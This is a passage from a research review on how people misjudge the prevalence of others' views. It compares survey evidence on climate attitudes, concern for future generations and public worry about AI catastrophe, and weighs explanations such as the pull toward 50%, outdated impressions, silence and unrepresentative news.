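| Canada | 83% | 67.3% | −15.7 | 59.0% |
| Italy | 86% | 71.3% | −14.7 | 54.6% |
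| Japan | 85% | 70.9% | −14.1 | 49.7% |
| China | 87% | 74.4% | −12.6 | 48.3% |
| India | 78% | 66.0% | −12.0 | 50.6% |
| Indonesia | 71% | 63.5% | −7.5 | 47.6% |

In every country, the average guess was too low but not below half, so the study found pluralistic ignorance without a false social reality. In Japan, China and Indonesia, slightly fewer than half of participants guessed too low, so some very low guesses pulled the average down. The error was less clearly shared in those countries than in Germany, where 70% guessed too low.

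Combining the two answers also hides some larger errors. Chinese participants' guesses were 17 points too high for the share of people who hold human activity mainly responsible, and 29 points too low for the share who hold it partly responsible. A researcher who asked only about the first group would have concluded that Chinese people overestimate concern about human influence on the climate. In all 11 countries, people also overestimated how common climate deniers were. Between 2% and 5% of each population said the climate was not changing, and the average guesses were 6 to 11 points too high.

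The surveys were two years apart, so the exact gaps are somewhat uncertain. The 2022 participants were also mostly urban, and more than half had a university degree, so their guesses may not represent those of each country's population.

### Giving 1% of one's income

The largest body of data comes from the Global Climate Change Survey, the study of 125 nations that Gavrilets and colleagues cite. The polling company Gallup interviewed 129,902 people for it in 2021 and 2022, and asked whether they would contribute 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. It then asked how many out of 100 other respondents in their country would be willing to do so. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but the mean guess was 43%, which is 26 points too low. This fits the definition of a false social reality, since people mistook a majority for a minority.

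The gap varied greatly between countries. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) calculated it for each country in the survey before testing whether AI models could predict people's guesses. The average was −28.7 points, with every country weighted equally. The gap was −44.3 points in Guinea and −41.5 in Afghanistan, compared with −12.6 in France and −12.0 in Thailand. Geiger and colleagues analysed 55 of the countries and found that people guessed too low in all of them. The underestimates ranged from 11.1 points in the United Kingdom to 42.8 in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

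This survey's strengths are that it used random national samples and asked both questions about the same contribution in the same interview. However, respondents could say yes without paying anything. Suppose a man in Lima is sure that most of his neighbours would agree to give 1% if an interviewer asked, but doubts that they would ever pay. If he answers that 35 out of 100 are "willing", he may be judging his neighbours quite well, yet he would be counted as too pessimistic.

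In a recent experiment, people were nearly right about how many others said they would donate to an environmental charity, but greatly overestimated how many did. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*, reports that researchers led by Kevin Tiede asked people whether they would donate 1% of their household income to WWF, and then gave them the chance. While 37% said they were willing, only 4% donated. Participants guessed on average that 34% had said yes and that 23% had donated.

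### Politicians and officials

Several studies suggest that people whose jobs depend on public opinion misjudge it. In August 2016, Mildenberger and Tingley asked just over 100 US congressional staff members what share of Americans wanted the government to regulate carbon dioxide as a pollutant. Staff members on both sides of the issue guessed below an outside estimate of national opinion. *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute* (Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti, 2025) reports a survey of 191 people at the 2024 assembly, who guessed what share of people worldwide would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. The mean guess was 37%, compared with 69% in the global survey.

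In the largest of these studies, *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain*, Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues (2026) emailed 6,074 politicians and received 1,599 usable responses, though staff may have filled in some of them. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how far the average citizen would accept various climate measures. They underestimated acceptance of taxes and laws, the hardest measures to pass, by 1.15 and 1.62 points respectively, whereas a sample of the public underestimated it by 0.33 and 0.43. The politicians were about right on public information campaigns, which ask less of people.

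### Why the size of the gap varies so much

People can misjudge how many others believe that humans cause climate change, worry about it, support a tax or would give up income, and they can be wrong about one of these without being wrong about another. In Indonesia, the gap was only −7.5 points for belief in human-caused climate change, the smallest of the 11 countries, but −36.5 points for giving 1% of income. Thailand's gaps were −16.4 and −12.0 points, respectively. So it makes little sense to call one country more prone to pluralistic ignorance about climate than another without naming the question.

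The studies also differed in how participants answered. Geiger and colleagues had them divide 100% among five answers, while Sparkman and colleagues asked for a separate percentage for each opinion.

The results from Germany show that the choice of benchmark can matter as much as the question. In an online survey, Sevincer and colleagues asked 1,034 members of the public the question about giving 1% of income, and they also used the answers of Gallup's German sample. The table also includes the gap that Powdthavee and Geiger calculated within Gallup's own sample.

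| Who guessed | Source of the actual share | Perception gap |
|---|---|---|
| Public, online sample | The same online sample | −14 |
| Public, Gallup sample | The same Gallup sample | −28 |
| Public, online sample | Gallup sample | −41 |
| Politicians or their offices | Online sample | −29 |
| Politicians or their offices | Gallup sample | −56 |

The same online guesses were 14 points too low by one benchmark and 41 by the other, because the share of people willing to give was about 27 points higher in Gallup's sample than in the online one. Gallup interviewed people by telephone, and some may have found it harder to refuse a good cause when speaking to a person. Opinion may also have changed between the surveys. For the public, the gaps of −14 and −28 are more reliable than −41, because each compares guesses with actual willingness in the same sample. The politicians' guesses have no such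 internal benchmark, so their error could plausibly be anywhere from large to very large.

### What the climate research establishes

People underestimate how many others share the majority's views on climate. Researchers have found this with matched question wording and with outside benchmarks, in random samples and in online panels, and for belief, worry, policies and money, so no single flaw in method is likely to explain it. *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* (2026) reports that 467 farmers and 1,200 other people in Ireland underestimated the public's worry about climate change, but that the farmers did not underestimate other farmers' worry.

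The evidence that people mistake a majority for a minority is narrower. It is strong for American climate policies, somewhat weaker for American worry because of the difference in wording, and uncertain for giving income because respondents may not have been sincere. People in all 11 countries knew that a majority believed in human-caused climate change, but underestimated how large it was.

The relative strength of false consensus also varies. In the American study, the differences between the parties were small compared with the error they all shared. In Ireland, people's guesses reflected their own worry more than a shared tendency to underestimate the worry of others.

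People do not underestimate every kind of support for climate action. Sevincer and colleagues describe a Belgian study in which local politicians underestimated public support for five of six climate policies. The exception was a meat tax, which the politicians correctly judged to be unpopular. Together with the overestimates of climate denial and of actual donations, this suggests that the error depends on how common a view or action really is, and that pessimism about other people does not fully explain it.

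## What is known about how people judge others' views of AI

No published survey appears to have asked people how many others worry about AI catastrophe, or how many support regulating AI. Pollsters have asked Americans in several ways for their own views on extinction from AI. A pollster or campaign group may have asked people to guess others' views without publicising the results, but for now there is no published perception gap for AI to compare with the gap of about −23 points that Sparkman and colleagues found for climate worry.

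The missing question would be easy to add to an existing survey. Every other month, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveys a sample of people around the world about AI. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports, for example, that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. If CIP also asked participants what percentage of people would say this, their guesses would show whether people realise how common that trust is. CIP could ask the same pair of questions about fear of extinction.

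No one has done this yet, so the closest evidence comes from studies of how people judge others' enthusiasm for and use of AI, and from two projects on concern for future generations.

### Enthusiasm for AI

The most direct evidence on how people judge others' views of AI concerns enthusiasm rather than worry. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), published in the *Journal of Applied Social Psychology*, reports an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with 261, 247 and 253 participants. People consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, which made them less willing to adopt it themselves. The effect was medium in size. Perceived risk explained part of it, as did outcome efficacy, which is roughly a person's confidence that an action will achieve its purpose.

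This result makes it harder to apply the climate findings directly to AI. Climate research suggests that the woman at the family dinner, who worries about AI and says nothing, is wrong to think her worry is unusual. But her nephew may be hiding how much he likes his chatbot because he wrongly assumes that his relatives disapprove of it. If people generally overestimate others' hostility to AI, they might even overestimate how many others worry about catastrophe.

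The four studies can't settle this. They had 1,070 participants in total and dealt with whether people want to use AI. Whether someone likes a translation tool is weak evidence of whether she fears extinction. The link with perceived risk is more relevant to catastrophe. If people judge AI to be riskier when they think others dislike it, beliefs about others' views could change how worried people are, not only how willing they are to say so.

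### Whether both errors can hold at once

People could underestimate both enthusiasm for AI and worry about AI catastrophe, because many people may feel both. Suppose 60% of a town like using AI and 60% are concerned that it could end humanity. At least 20% must then feel both ways, since the two groups add up to 120%. If residents guess on average that each group makes up 45%, they underestimate both by 15 points. Such overlap is realistic, since in YouGov's second survey of April 2023, people who used AI tools often were more likely to be concerned about extinction than people who never used them.

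The two errors are harder to combine when a single question covers both attitudes. Suppose a survey asks whether AI is good for society, bad for society or neither, and participants guess what percentage of the public gives each answer. Their errors across the three answers must add up to zero, because the actual and guessed percentages both total 100%. The table gives three possible sets of average guesses, each putting enthusiasm 10 points too low.

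| Answer | Actual share | Guess A | Guess B | Guess C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | 30% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Neither | 25% | 45% | 35% | 25% |
| AI is bad for society | 45% | 35% | 45% | 55% |

A finding that people underestimate how many others are enthusiastic about AI is consistent with three different guesses about the critics. People may underestimate the number of critics too, and overestimate how many have no strong view (guess A), they may estimate the number of critics correctly (guess B), or they may overestimate it (guess C). If the survey offered only "good" and "bad" as answers, anyone who underestimated the share choosing one would have to overestimate the share choosing the other.

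Few voters name AI as a top issue, so somebody who rarely hears it mentioned could conclude that most people have no opinion about it. People might instead overestimate others' worry if they see themselves as open to new technology and others as afraid of it. Nobody seems to have tested which explanation is closer to the truth.

Geiger and colleagues found that people in all 11 countries they studied underestimated how many others believed human activity is partly responsible for climate change. In seven of those countries, people also underestimated how many believed it is mainly responsible, but in the other four they overestimated this. The direction of the error can therefore depend on the exact view in question. A researcher studying worry about AI catastrophe would have to ask people how many others have that specific worry, rather than rely on their guesses about general attitudes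 to AI.

### How many others use AI

Other studies examine what people assume about others' use of AI. They test whether people have an accurate picture of their peers' behaviour, but they don't measure what people believe about their peers' opinions.

*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that students at an elite college thought, on average, that 65.2% of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork. The actual share who used it at least occasionally was 61.6%. This gap of about 4 points is far smaller than the gaps for climate. However, students guessed how many peers used AI "regularly", while the actual figure includes occasional users. The share of regular users is probably below 61.6%, so the students' overestimate was probably larger than 4 points.

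The guesses also varied much less between groups of students than actual use did. AI use ranged from 53% to 81%, but the groups' average guesses all lay between 64% and 69%. Groups that used AI more guessed somewhat higher, which suggests that students judged the college partly by the people around them. This would also fit the false consensus effect, since a group with more users has more people who could project their own habits onto others.

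People may also overlook AI in private messages. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, found that people formed overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though many people now use generative AI. This finding concerns impressions of the senders, so it doesn't show how far people misjudge the number of others who use AI. One possible reason for the finding is that AI use is hard to see in a message. Students see classmates with a chatbot open in the library, but an email gives little sign of whether AI helped write it. Worry about extinction is even less visible, since it need not produce any behaviour. If visibility matters, we should expect people to misjudge how common this worry is, though not necessarily to underestimate it.

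*Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes a third study, published in the *British Journal of Psychology*, in which people expected others to use AI communication tools more often than they would themselves. This can't be true of people on average, so participants may have overestimated others' use or understated their own. The second explanation is credible because the same research found that people thought less well of secret AI use than of openly disclosed use when they compared the two. As in the Princeton drinking studies, people can appear to misjudge others when they have actually described themselves too favorably.

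An experiment registered by researchers in Australia asks university students to guess what percentage of others hold particular views, including their peers' moral attitudes to generative AI and employers' attitudes to it. It could show whether students misjudge how many others disapprove of AI, as well as how many use it. However, disapproving of a classmate's chatbot-written essay is very different from fearing extinction.

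### What people think AI does to others

People tend to think that AI affects others more than themselves. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 2,000 British adults in April 2026, 60% thought AI had harmed other people's ability to think, and 27% thought it had harmed their own. It reports a similar split over jobs, with 69% of workers worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI but 55% not worried that AI would replace them.

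Neither pair of figures shows a perception gap, because respondents did not estimate how many others AI had affected. If AI had harmed the thinking of 27% of the public, everyone could correctly say that it had harmed other people's thinking. Similarly, a nurse who feels secure in their job may sensibly worry about what mass unemployment would do to the country.

These judgments could still affect what people believe about others' worry. The third-person effect is the tendency to think that media influence others more than oneself. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I see a double-edged sword*, looked for it in a national survey of 1,004 Americans about ChatGPT, and found that the gaps people saw between themselves and others predicted their attitudes to regulating ChatGPT and to teaching the public about it. Someone who thinks chatbots have made his neighbours gullible may well assume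 that they haven't noticed any danger, and so underestimate their worry. Someone else with the same low opinion may assume that his neighbours panic about every new machine, and so overestimate their worry. The third-person effect therefore doesn't clearly predict whether people will overestimate or underestimate others' worry about AI catastrophe.

The British survey also found a low guess on a question about the economy, which didn't involve anyone's opinions. Asked what share of workers had jobs with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, the public gave a median answer of 35%, while the International Monetary Fund's estimate is 70%. So if Americans guessed that 35% of others were worried about AI catastrophe when the true share was 70%, the error might not come from anything specific to how people judge one another's views.

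### How far ahead others look

Concern for future generations is more closely related to AI catastrophe, because human extinction would prevent those generations from existing. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026), in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, tested whether Americans recognise this concern in one another. They recruited two online samples of about 500 people each, with quotas to match the national population. People in the first sample gave their own views, and people in the second guessed what the average American would say.

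The main question used a diagram of nested circles, from an inner circle of strong moral concern to the area outside the moral boundary. Participants placed the present generation and each of the next 50 generations in the diagram, counting 25 years as a generation. The researchers recorded each person's "indifference point", the generation from which everyone further in the future fell outside the boundary. Participants also answered two simpler questions about how many future generations society should consider when making collective decisions and how many future generations elected officials should consider when making laws.

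| Measure | Actual average | Average guess | Difference in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation at which moral concern ends | 28.1 | 21.1 | −7.0 |
| Generations to consider in collective decisions | 16.8 | 13.3 | −3.6 |
| Generations to consider in government decisions | 15.6 | 12.6 | −3.0 |

People guessed too low on all three. Law and colleagues describe the first error as 150 years, though seven generations of 25 years come to about 175. Their statistical test treated the first sample's averages as exact, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Accounting for the uncertainty in both samples, all three differences are still larger than chance would easily produce.

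The paper's claim that Americans "drastically" underestimate one another's concern is too strong for these results. Cohen's d, a common way to compare gaps in different units, is here the difference between the actual average and the average guess, divided by the spread of the guesses. It was between 0.24 and 0.35 for the three gaps, which most psychologists would call small, compared with 0.92 for the climate worry that Sparkman and colleagues studied. Even if everyone's guess rose by three or seven generations, the new guesses would overlap heavily with the old ones.

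Part of the difference could also come from how participants interpret "average". Answers about collective decisions ranged from 0 to 50 generations, with a mean and standard deviation of about 17. This wide spread suggests that some very high answers pulled the mean up. A participant who pictured a typical American may have estimated the median, which would be lower, and she would count as too pessimistic even if her estimate was correct. The same problem would arise if a survey asked what chance of extinction from AI the average American expects. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, the median answer was 15% and the mean was 26%, so a guess of 15% would be correct if compared with the median but 11 percentage points too low if compared with the mean.

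People might also exaggerate their concern for future generations because it is admirable. Law and colleagues think this unlikely, arguing that people who believe others don't care have no reason to pretend to care in order to fit in. This is a good reason to doubt that people exaggerate to fit in, but they may also want to seem better than average, which would be easier if they believed others cared little. People have less reason to exaggerate worry about AI catastrophe because it is not obviously a virtue. Some may even hide it from a pollster for fear of sounding foolish.

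### Policies for future generations

The same team found much larger errors when it asked about policies. For research published in 2025, the polling company Verasight recruited two samples of 1,000 American adults and weighted them to match the population. In July 2024, the first sample rated 20 policies and institutions meant to protect future generations. About three weeks later, the second sample guessed what percentage of Americans supported each one.

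Average support across the 20 policies was about 80%, but people guessed about 41% on average, nearly 40 points too low. Support for individual policies ranged from 69.9% to 86.8%, and the average guesses were 28 to 46 points too low. This was a false social reality, in which people mistake a majority view for a minority one, as Americans do with climate policies. The researchers had found the same error in two earlier online samples.

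The table shows how support for five of the policies differed by party.

| Policy | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A committee to check that spending for future generations is honest and successful | 86.8% | 91.2% | 83.6% |
| A Social Security reform that lowers the cost of living | 83.3% | 85.6% | 82.3% |
| Mandatory retirement at 75 for all US officials | 75.8% | 82.1% | 70.3% |
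| A United Nations conference on protecting future generations | 74.0% | 88.9% | 61.5% |
| A law to move from fossil fuels to renewable energy | 69.9% | 91.4% | 47.9% |

The law on renewable energy was the only one of the 20 without majority support among Republicans. Yet both parties' supporters underestimated national support by similar amounts, about 27 to 46 points for Democrats and 31 to 46 for Republicans. So people can badly misjudge support even for ideas that the parties agree on. Democrats and Republicans differ less over AI than over climate, but they may still misjudge what others think about it.

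The 2025 research also shows that large errors can coexist with false consensus. A fifth of participants felt a strong duty to future people that hardly weakened even for people living a million years from now. On average, this group guessed that 52% of Americans supported the policies, while everyone else guessed 39%, both far below 80%.

None of the 20 policies concerns AI. In an article about their later study, the researchers list AI regulation as one way to take future people into account (The Conversation, 2026), but only as an example, and neither project included a question about AI. People can also support AI regulation because they fear for themselves and their children, without thinking of future generations.

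The way the researchers chose and worded the policies probably made the gaps larger. They began with a list of 50 and kept the 20 that had the most support in a pilot study. If people guess around 40% for almost any policy, choosing the most popular ones guarantees a large gap. Some of the wording was also hard to disagree with, since few people would oppose honest spending. The descriptions mostly left out costs and trade-offs, as the researchers acknowledge, and a participant who guessed low may have been thinking of a real bill that included them.

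The answer scale may also have raised measured support. It had six points, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no midpoint, and the researchers counted the upper three as support. If 20% of people have no view on a policy but must pick a side, and three quarters of them pick "somewhat support", measured support rises by 15 points. Participants in the second sample who correctly estimated the share of genuine supporters would then appear to guess 15 points too low. Even an effect that large would explain less than half of the average gap, so people probably did underestimate support for these policies by a wide margin.

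Errors about policies were much larger than errors about moral concern, and the reason is less clear. The policy gaps ranged from 0.93 to 1.70 in Cohen's d, several times the values for generations. The two projects used different kinds of questions and samples, so the comparison can't show that people understand one another's values better than their politics. A forecast for AI therefore depends on which project it is based on. Judging by the policy results, Americans might greatly underestimate how many others want AI companies regulated, while the study of generations would suggest only a modest error about how much others care whether humanity survives.

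### People who work on AI

In at least one survey, AI researchers misjudged one another's views by large margins. In May and June 2022, the NLP Community Metasurvey asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that produced chatbots, what they thought about disputed questions and how they expected their colleagues to answer. Only 17% agreed that larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, while respondents had predicted about 47%. They also overestimated their colleagues' confidence in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, and underestimated how many thought linguistic theory was important.

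In the survey, 36% of respondents thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a disaster this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Finding such a disaster plausible is weaker than predicting it, and it might leave most of humanity alive. The organisers emphasised errors about technical questions, so the survey is better evidence that experts can misjudge opinion in their own field than that they misjudge their colleagues' fears. It also predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and both the technology and researchers' opinions of it have changed greatly since.

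Some anecdotal evidence suggests that people who work on AI also misjudge the public. In November 2025, the podcast host Robert Wiblin published an interview with Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center. In it, a speaker who thinks about AI all day describes people in the field as "completely out of touch" with how the public feels. The speaker was struck by the kinds of worry people reported, such as losing abilities and relationships, which the speaker shared but would not have put first. The remark is therefore more about what people worry about than how many worry, and it includes no estimate to compare with a poll.

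Some advocates of caution assume that the public underestimates how many others share its concern. In one online discussion, a commenter cited a survey in which 55% of Americans agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and argued that people now need to learn that they are in the majority. But the commenter had no evidence of how common Americans think this view is. Advocates who were surprised by early polls may have underestimated public concern themselves, but the rest of the public may not have made the same mistake.

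### Politicians

No survey appears to have asked politicians what share of the public worries about AI or wants it regulated. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, but asked about the officials' own expectations of AI and their views on how governments should regulate it. We can't infer from their answers whether an official who favours strict rules thinks voters favour them too.

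The climate studies suggest that politicians are likely to misjudge public opinion on AI, since German politicians and American congressional staff both underestimated public support for climate measures. Such errors extend beyond climate. Research by Mildenberger, Stokes and others found that senior congressional staff systematically misjudged constituents' opinions. In 2012 and 2014, American politicians of both parties also greatly overestimated how many of their constituents supported conservative policies, perhaps because Republican citizens were more likely to contact them. On AI, the direction of the error could depend on whether politicians hear more from worried parents or from technology companies.

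## Why people misjudge how common a view is

No published study has measured the gap between how many people worry about AI catastrophe and how many are thought to, so the best way to predict it is to look at what causes similar gaps on other subjects. Research on how people estimate public opinion about climate change and the size of ethnic and religious groups offers several explanations. Some imply that people underestimate how common worry about AI is, while others could lead them to overestimate it.

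### The pull toward the middle

People tend to guess large shares too low and small shares too high. When most people hold a view, this error alone can make them look pessimistic about how many others share it.

Kevin Tiede and two colleagues found this pattern in surveys about climate action in Germany and the United States in 2024 and 2025. The first was the WWF donation experiment. Milligan describes two more. In one, participants read a constitutional complaint, led by Greenpeace, that demanded stricter climate policies from the German government. They said whether they would join it as claimants or donate to it, and had the chance to do so. They also guessed how many others had agreed and how many had acted. In the other, the more pages of an online task participants completed, the more money went to WWF. They guessed how many pages others had completed. They also reported their own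 habits and their support for eight climate policies, and estimated other people's.

Participants underestimated support for popular policies and overestimated support for unpopular, restrictive ones. They also underestimated how many people had common climate-friendly habits and overestimated how many had rare ones. If people were simply pessimistic about one another, they would have guessed too low throughout. University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published* quotes Tiede as saying that part of what researchers have called pluralistic ignorance could come from "very general thought processes when estimating proportions".

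A simple model shows what this would mean for AI:

estimate = w × actual share + (1 − w) × 50

The weight w ranges from 0, where everyone guesses 50%, to 1, where people guess correctly. With w = 0.5, guesses fall halfway between the truth and 50%, so people would guess 61.5% for a view that 73% hold and 30% for a view that 10% hold.

In Quinnipiac's poll, a majority (73%) were concerned about extinction, so people would be expected to underestimate how common that concern is. In The Argument's poll, only 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and people would be expected to guess too high, at 38.5%. The same person could therefore underestimate how many others are concerned about extinction and overestimate how many think it likely.

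Whatever the value of w, the pull alone never brings the estimate for a majority view below 50%. So when people guess about 40% for such a view, as Americans did for support for climate policies, something else must be lowering their guesses.

### How well the pull fits the evidence

The pull toward the middle is well documented in estimates of the sizes of social groups. *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) reanalysed a 2014 survey in which 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated the share of their country's population that was immigrant, Muslim, Christian, over 65 and so on. In 95 of 98 cases, the average guess was too high for a small group or too low for a large one. Adjusting for the pull reduced the typical error from 17 percentage points to 6. In a second survey, 38,339 Europeans estimated the share of foreign-born people in their country,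 and the same adjustment reduced the error from 9 points to 5.

Landy and colleagues chose the strength and centre of the pull to fit these same surveys, which guaranteed some improvement. But the fit is still impressive, because they adjusted only two numbers to match 98 averages.

Some researchers argue that guessing toward the middle can be sensible. Someone who has met almost no Cambodian Americans may reasonably suspect that her acquaintances are unrepresentative, and so guess higher than her experience suggests. This makes her guesses more accurate on average, although she will overestimate groups that really are tiny.

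Their model uses odds rather than percentages. If 73% of people are concerned and 27% are not, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7. The model is:

estimated odds = (actual odds)^w × (odds at the centre)^(1 − w)

If the centre is 50% (odds of 1) and w = 0.5, the estimated odds are the square root of the actual odds. For a view that about 73% hold, the actual odds are 2.7, the estimated odds are about 1.64, and the guess is 62%. For a view that 10% hold, the actual odds are one to nine, the estimated odds are one to three, and the guess is 25%. The table compares the two models for several measures of worry about AI.

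| View | Source | Actual share | Guess, simple model | Guess, odds model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University | 73% | 61.5% | 62% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 45% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Thinks extinction from AI likely | Jain | 27% | 38.5% | 38% |
| Names AI as one of two top issues | Jain | 6% | 28% | 20% |

The models give similar results except when a view is rare. For a view that 1% hold, the simple model gives an implausible 25.5% and the odds model gives 9%. The simple model is accurate enough for concern about extinction but not for fringe opinions. In the YouGov row, concern falls just short of a majority, so the pull toward 50% would produce a slight overestimate.

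Adjusting for the pull can reverse the apparent direction of an error. People in every country in the 2014 survey overestimated the number of immigrants, sometimes by a factor of eight, but in most countries they guessed lower than the model predicts for a group of that size. Similarly, if people guessed that 33% of voters think extinction from AI is likely, they would be 6 points too high. But the pull alone would put them at about 38%, so something else would have to be lowering their guesses.

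### Whether people believe the numbers they give

People's survey guesses about a group's size may not match what they believe, because, as *The psychophysics of society* points out, they have to convert a vague impression into a number. If the distortion arises only during that conversion, it may have no effect on someone at a family dinner who isn't thinking in percentages. Landy and colleagues suspect that similar distortions affect decisions such as voting, but their surveys could not test this.

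*Cognitive uncertainty* notes that answers also shift toward an intermediate value if people sometimes choose at random, so guesswork can be mistaken for a pull toward that value. If half of a sample knew the true share and the other half picked numbers at random, the average guess would be the same as in the model with w = 0.5.

Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate*, used the pull toward 50% to explain why Americans overestimate the size of minorities. In reply, Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that part of the error lies in perception itself. They cite experiments in which people looked at sets of faces. When 45% of the faces were Black, the average estimate was above 50%, which a pull toward 50% cannot produce. People also overestimated White faces less than Black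 faces when either group made up a quarter of the set. Kardosh and Sklar conclude that minorities stand out in attention and memory, though they accept that the pull probably contributes too.

Views, like faces, can stand out. An acquaintance who expects AI to kill everyone is easier to remember than ten who are somewhat concerned. So people may overestimate the share who think extinction is likely by more than the pull predicts. They may also overestimate how many others love AI, if the enthusiasts they know are equally memorable.

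The format of the question also affects people's guesses. YouGov points out that misestimation is easier in surveys where the shares people give don't have to add up to 100%. If people must divide 100% among several answers, the natural default is an equal split, not 50%. Quinnipiac's question has four answers, so the default for each is 25%. With w = 0.5, people would guess 31.5% for "very concerned", below the actual 38%. If a pollster asked about "very concerned" alone, the default would be 50% and people would guess 44%, which is too high. With either format, they would guess about 61.5% for "very" and "somewhat" combined.

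### Why the pull is not enough

The pull toward 50% explains only part of the gap for climate worry. With 66% of Americans worried and w = 0.5, the mean guess should have been 58%, but Sparkman and colleagues found 43.3%. The pull therefore accounts for 8 of the 23 points by which people underestimated climate worry. For the policies to protect future generations, which had average support of about 80%, it accounts for 15 of the 39 points.

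Tiede's first survey also fits the model imperfectly. In that survey, 37% of participants were willing to donate, so a pull toward 50% should have raised the average guess above 37%, but it was 34%.

A pull toward a lower point would fit better. With a centre of 32.5% and w of one third, the simple model matches the survey's figures of 34% for willingness and 23% for actual donations. Any two data points allow such a fit, but the same values also give 43.7% for American climate worry, almost exactly what people guessed. They fit climate policies less well, giving 44% for the carbon tax when people guessed 36.6%. For Quinnipiac's question about AI, they give 46%, so people would mistake a majority for a minority.

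This describes the error without explaining it. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* warns that it is circular to infer low expectations from low guesses and then use those expectations to explain the guesses. An explanation needs some independent reason why people start from a third rather than a half.

### Impressions that are out of date

One possible reason is that people judge opinion by how it used to be. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* reviews studies of White Americans whose own support for segregation had faded but who thought most other White people still favoured it. The review also describes research in Switzerland that found pluralistic ignorance about a newer controversy, parenting by same-sex female couples, but not about an older one, mothers who work. We would expect this if perceptions eventually catch up with actual opinion. In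 the mathematical model by Gavrilets and colleagues, how quickly they catch up depends partly on whether a culture has strict or flexible norms.

Sparkman and colleagues think a similar delay may affect climate opinion, especially where attitudes have changed but policy has not. But they surveyed people only once, so they could not test this. Comparing people's guesses with older polls would test it, because guesses that lag should resemble the results from an earlier year.

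For AI, how much this delay matters depends on which polls we use. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race was 46% in April 2023 and 45% in April 2026, so a three-year-old impression would be nearly right. An impression from late 2024, when the share was 36%, would be 9 points too low. The error could be larger for impressions of liberals, whose concern has risen much more, and for impressions of the whole public if Quinnipiac's 73% partly reflects a real increase during 2026.

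People can also overestimate worry when their impressions are out of date. Anyone who judged by the spring of 2023 would have guessed too high in late 2024, after concern had fallen.

### Silence and government inaction

People may also take silence for lack of concern. In an experiment by Miller and a colleague, participants could ask the experimenter to clarify a confusing assignment. Those who kept quiet for fear of embarrassment assumed the others had kept quiet because they were not confused. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* suggests that people feel their own embarrassment but cannot see anyone else's. People also overestimate how visible their feelings are, so the woman at dinner may think her unease shows while everyone else looks calm.

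The experiment is good evidence that people misread silence when everyone is hiding the same feeling. But people may often be silent about AI because it is rarely on their minds. In that case, the woman would be right that another guest isn't thinking about AI, and wrong only if she concluded that he would be unconcerned if asked.

If people judge how common worry is by how often they hear about it, they should underestimate both the majority who are concerned and the minority who think extinction is likely, unless that minority talks about it unusually often. The pull toward the middle instead raises guesses about the minority.

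Some climate evidence fits this explanation. In Tiede's surveys, people who discussed climate change more often gave higher estimates of others' support, but they may also have been more concerned themselves and assumed that others agreed. Sparkman and colleagues counted 1,046 climate and environmental protests with at least 100 attendees over five years. After adjusting for personal traits, they found an average underestimate of 25.9 points in the states with the most protests per person and 28.3 in those with the fewest. Visible action may therefore help, but people's estimates were far too low even in the states with the most protests.

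Government inaction could also mislead people, because someone who sees no strong law on AI may infer that few voters want one. Verhoeven (2025) argues in *There is a mismatch between what governments decide on AI regulation* that policy departs from what the public wants. If she is right, policy is a poor guide to opinion. In Annenberg's 2026 survey, majorities in both parties said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. But whether people infer opinion from policy remains largely untested. Researchers could test this by comparing people's guesses about public opinion before and after a major AI law passes.

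### Friends and news

When most people hold a view, the habit of befriending those who agree should make most people overestimate how common it is, so this habit is unlikely to explain why they underestimate it. Suppose 73% of people worry about AI catastrophe, and everyone is twice as likely to know any given person who shares their view as any given person who doesn't. About 84% of a worried person's contacts would then be worried, compared with 57% of an unworried person's. If both groups judged the country by their contacts, their average guess would be 77%, 4 points too high.

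*Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* tests this idea with two computer models of social networks. In both, simulated people estimate public support by averaging their own opinion with those of their contacts. The researchers set actual support at two thirds and varied how strongly supporters and opponents each preferred contacts who agreed with them. Only about 6% of the combinations in one model, and 3% in the other, produced an average underestimate of 25 to 30 points, as in the American survey. Supporters underestimated their own numbers only when they preferred opponents as contacts, which is unlikely in practice.

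When the models also pulled people's estimates toward 50%, both sides could underestimate support under more realistic conditions, but gaps above 20 points still required supporters to seek out opponents. The models leave out polls, elections and strangers, which also teach people about public opinion. Still, the network study makes it unlikely that having like-minded friends is the main cause of the climate gap.

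Unrepresentative news is a more promising explanation. In one version of the model, the researchers moved opponents of climate policy into the best-connected positions to simulate extra media prominence. Moving fewer than 10% of the simulated people was enough to make both sides underestimate support for the policy, and opponents underestimated it more.

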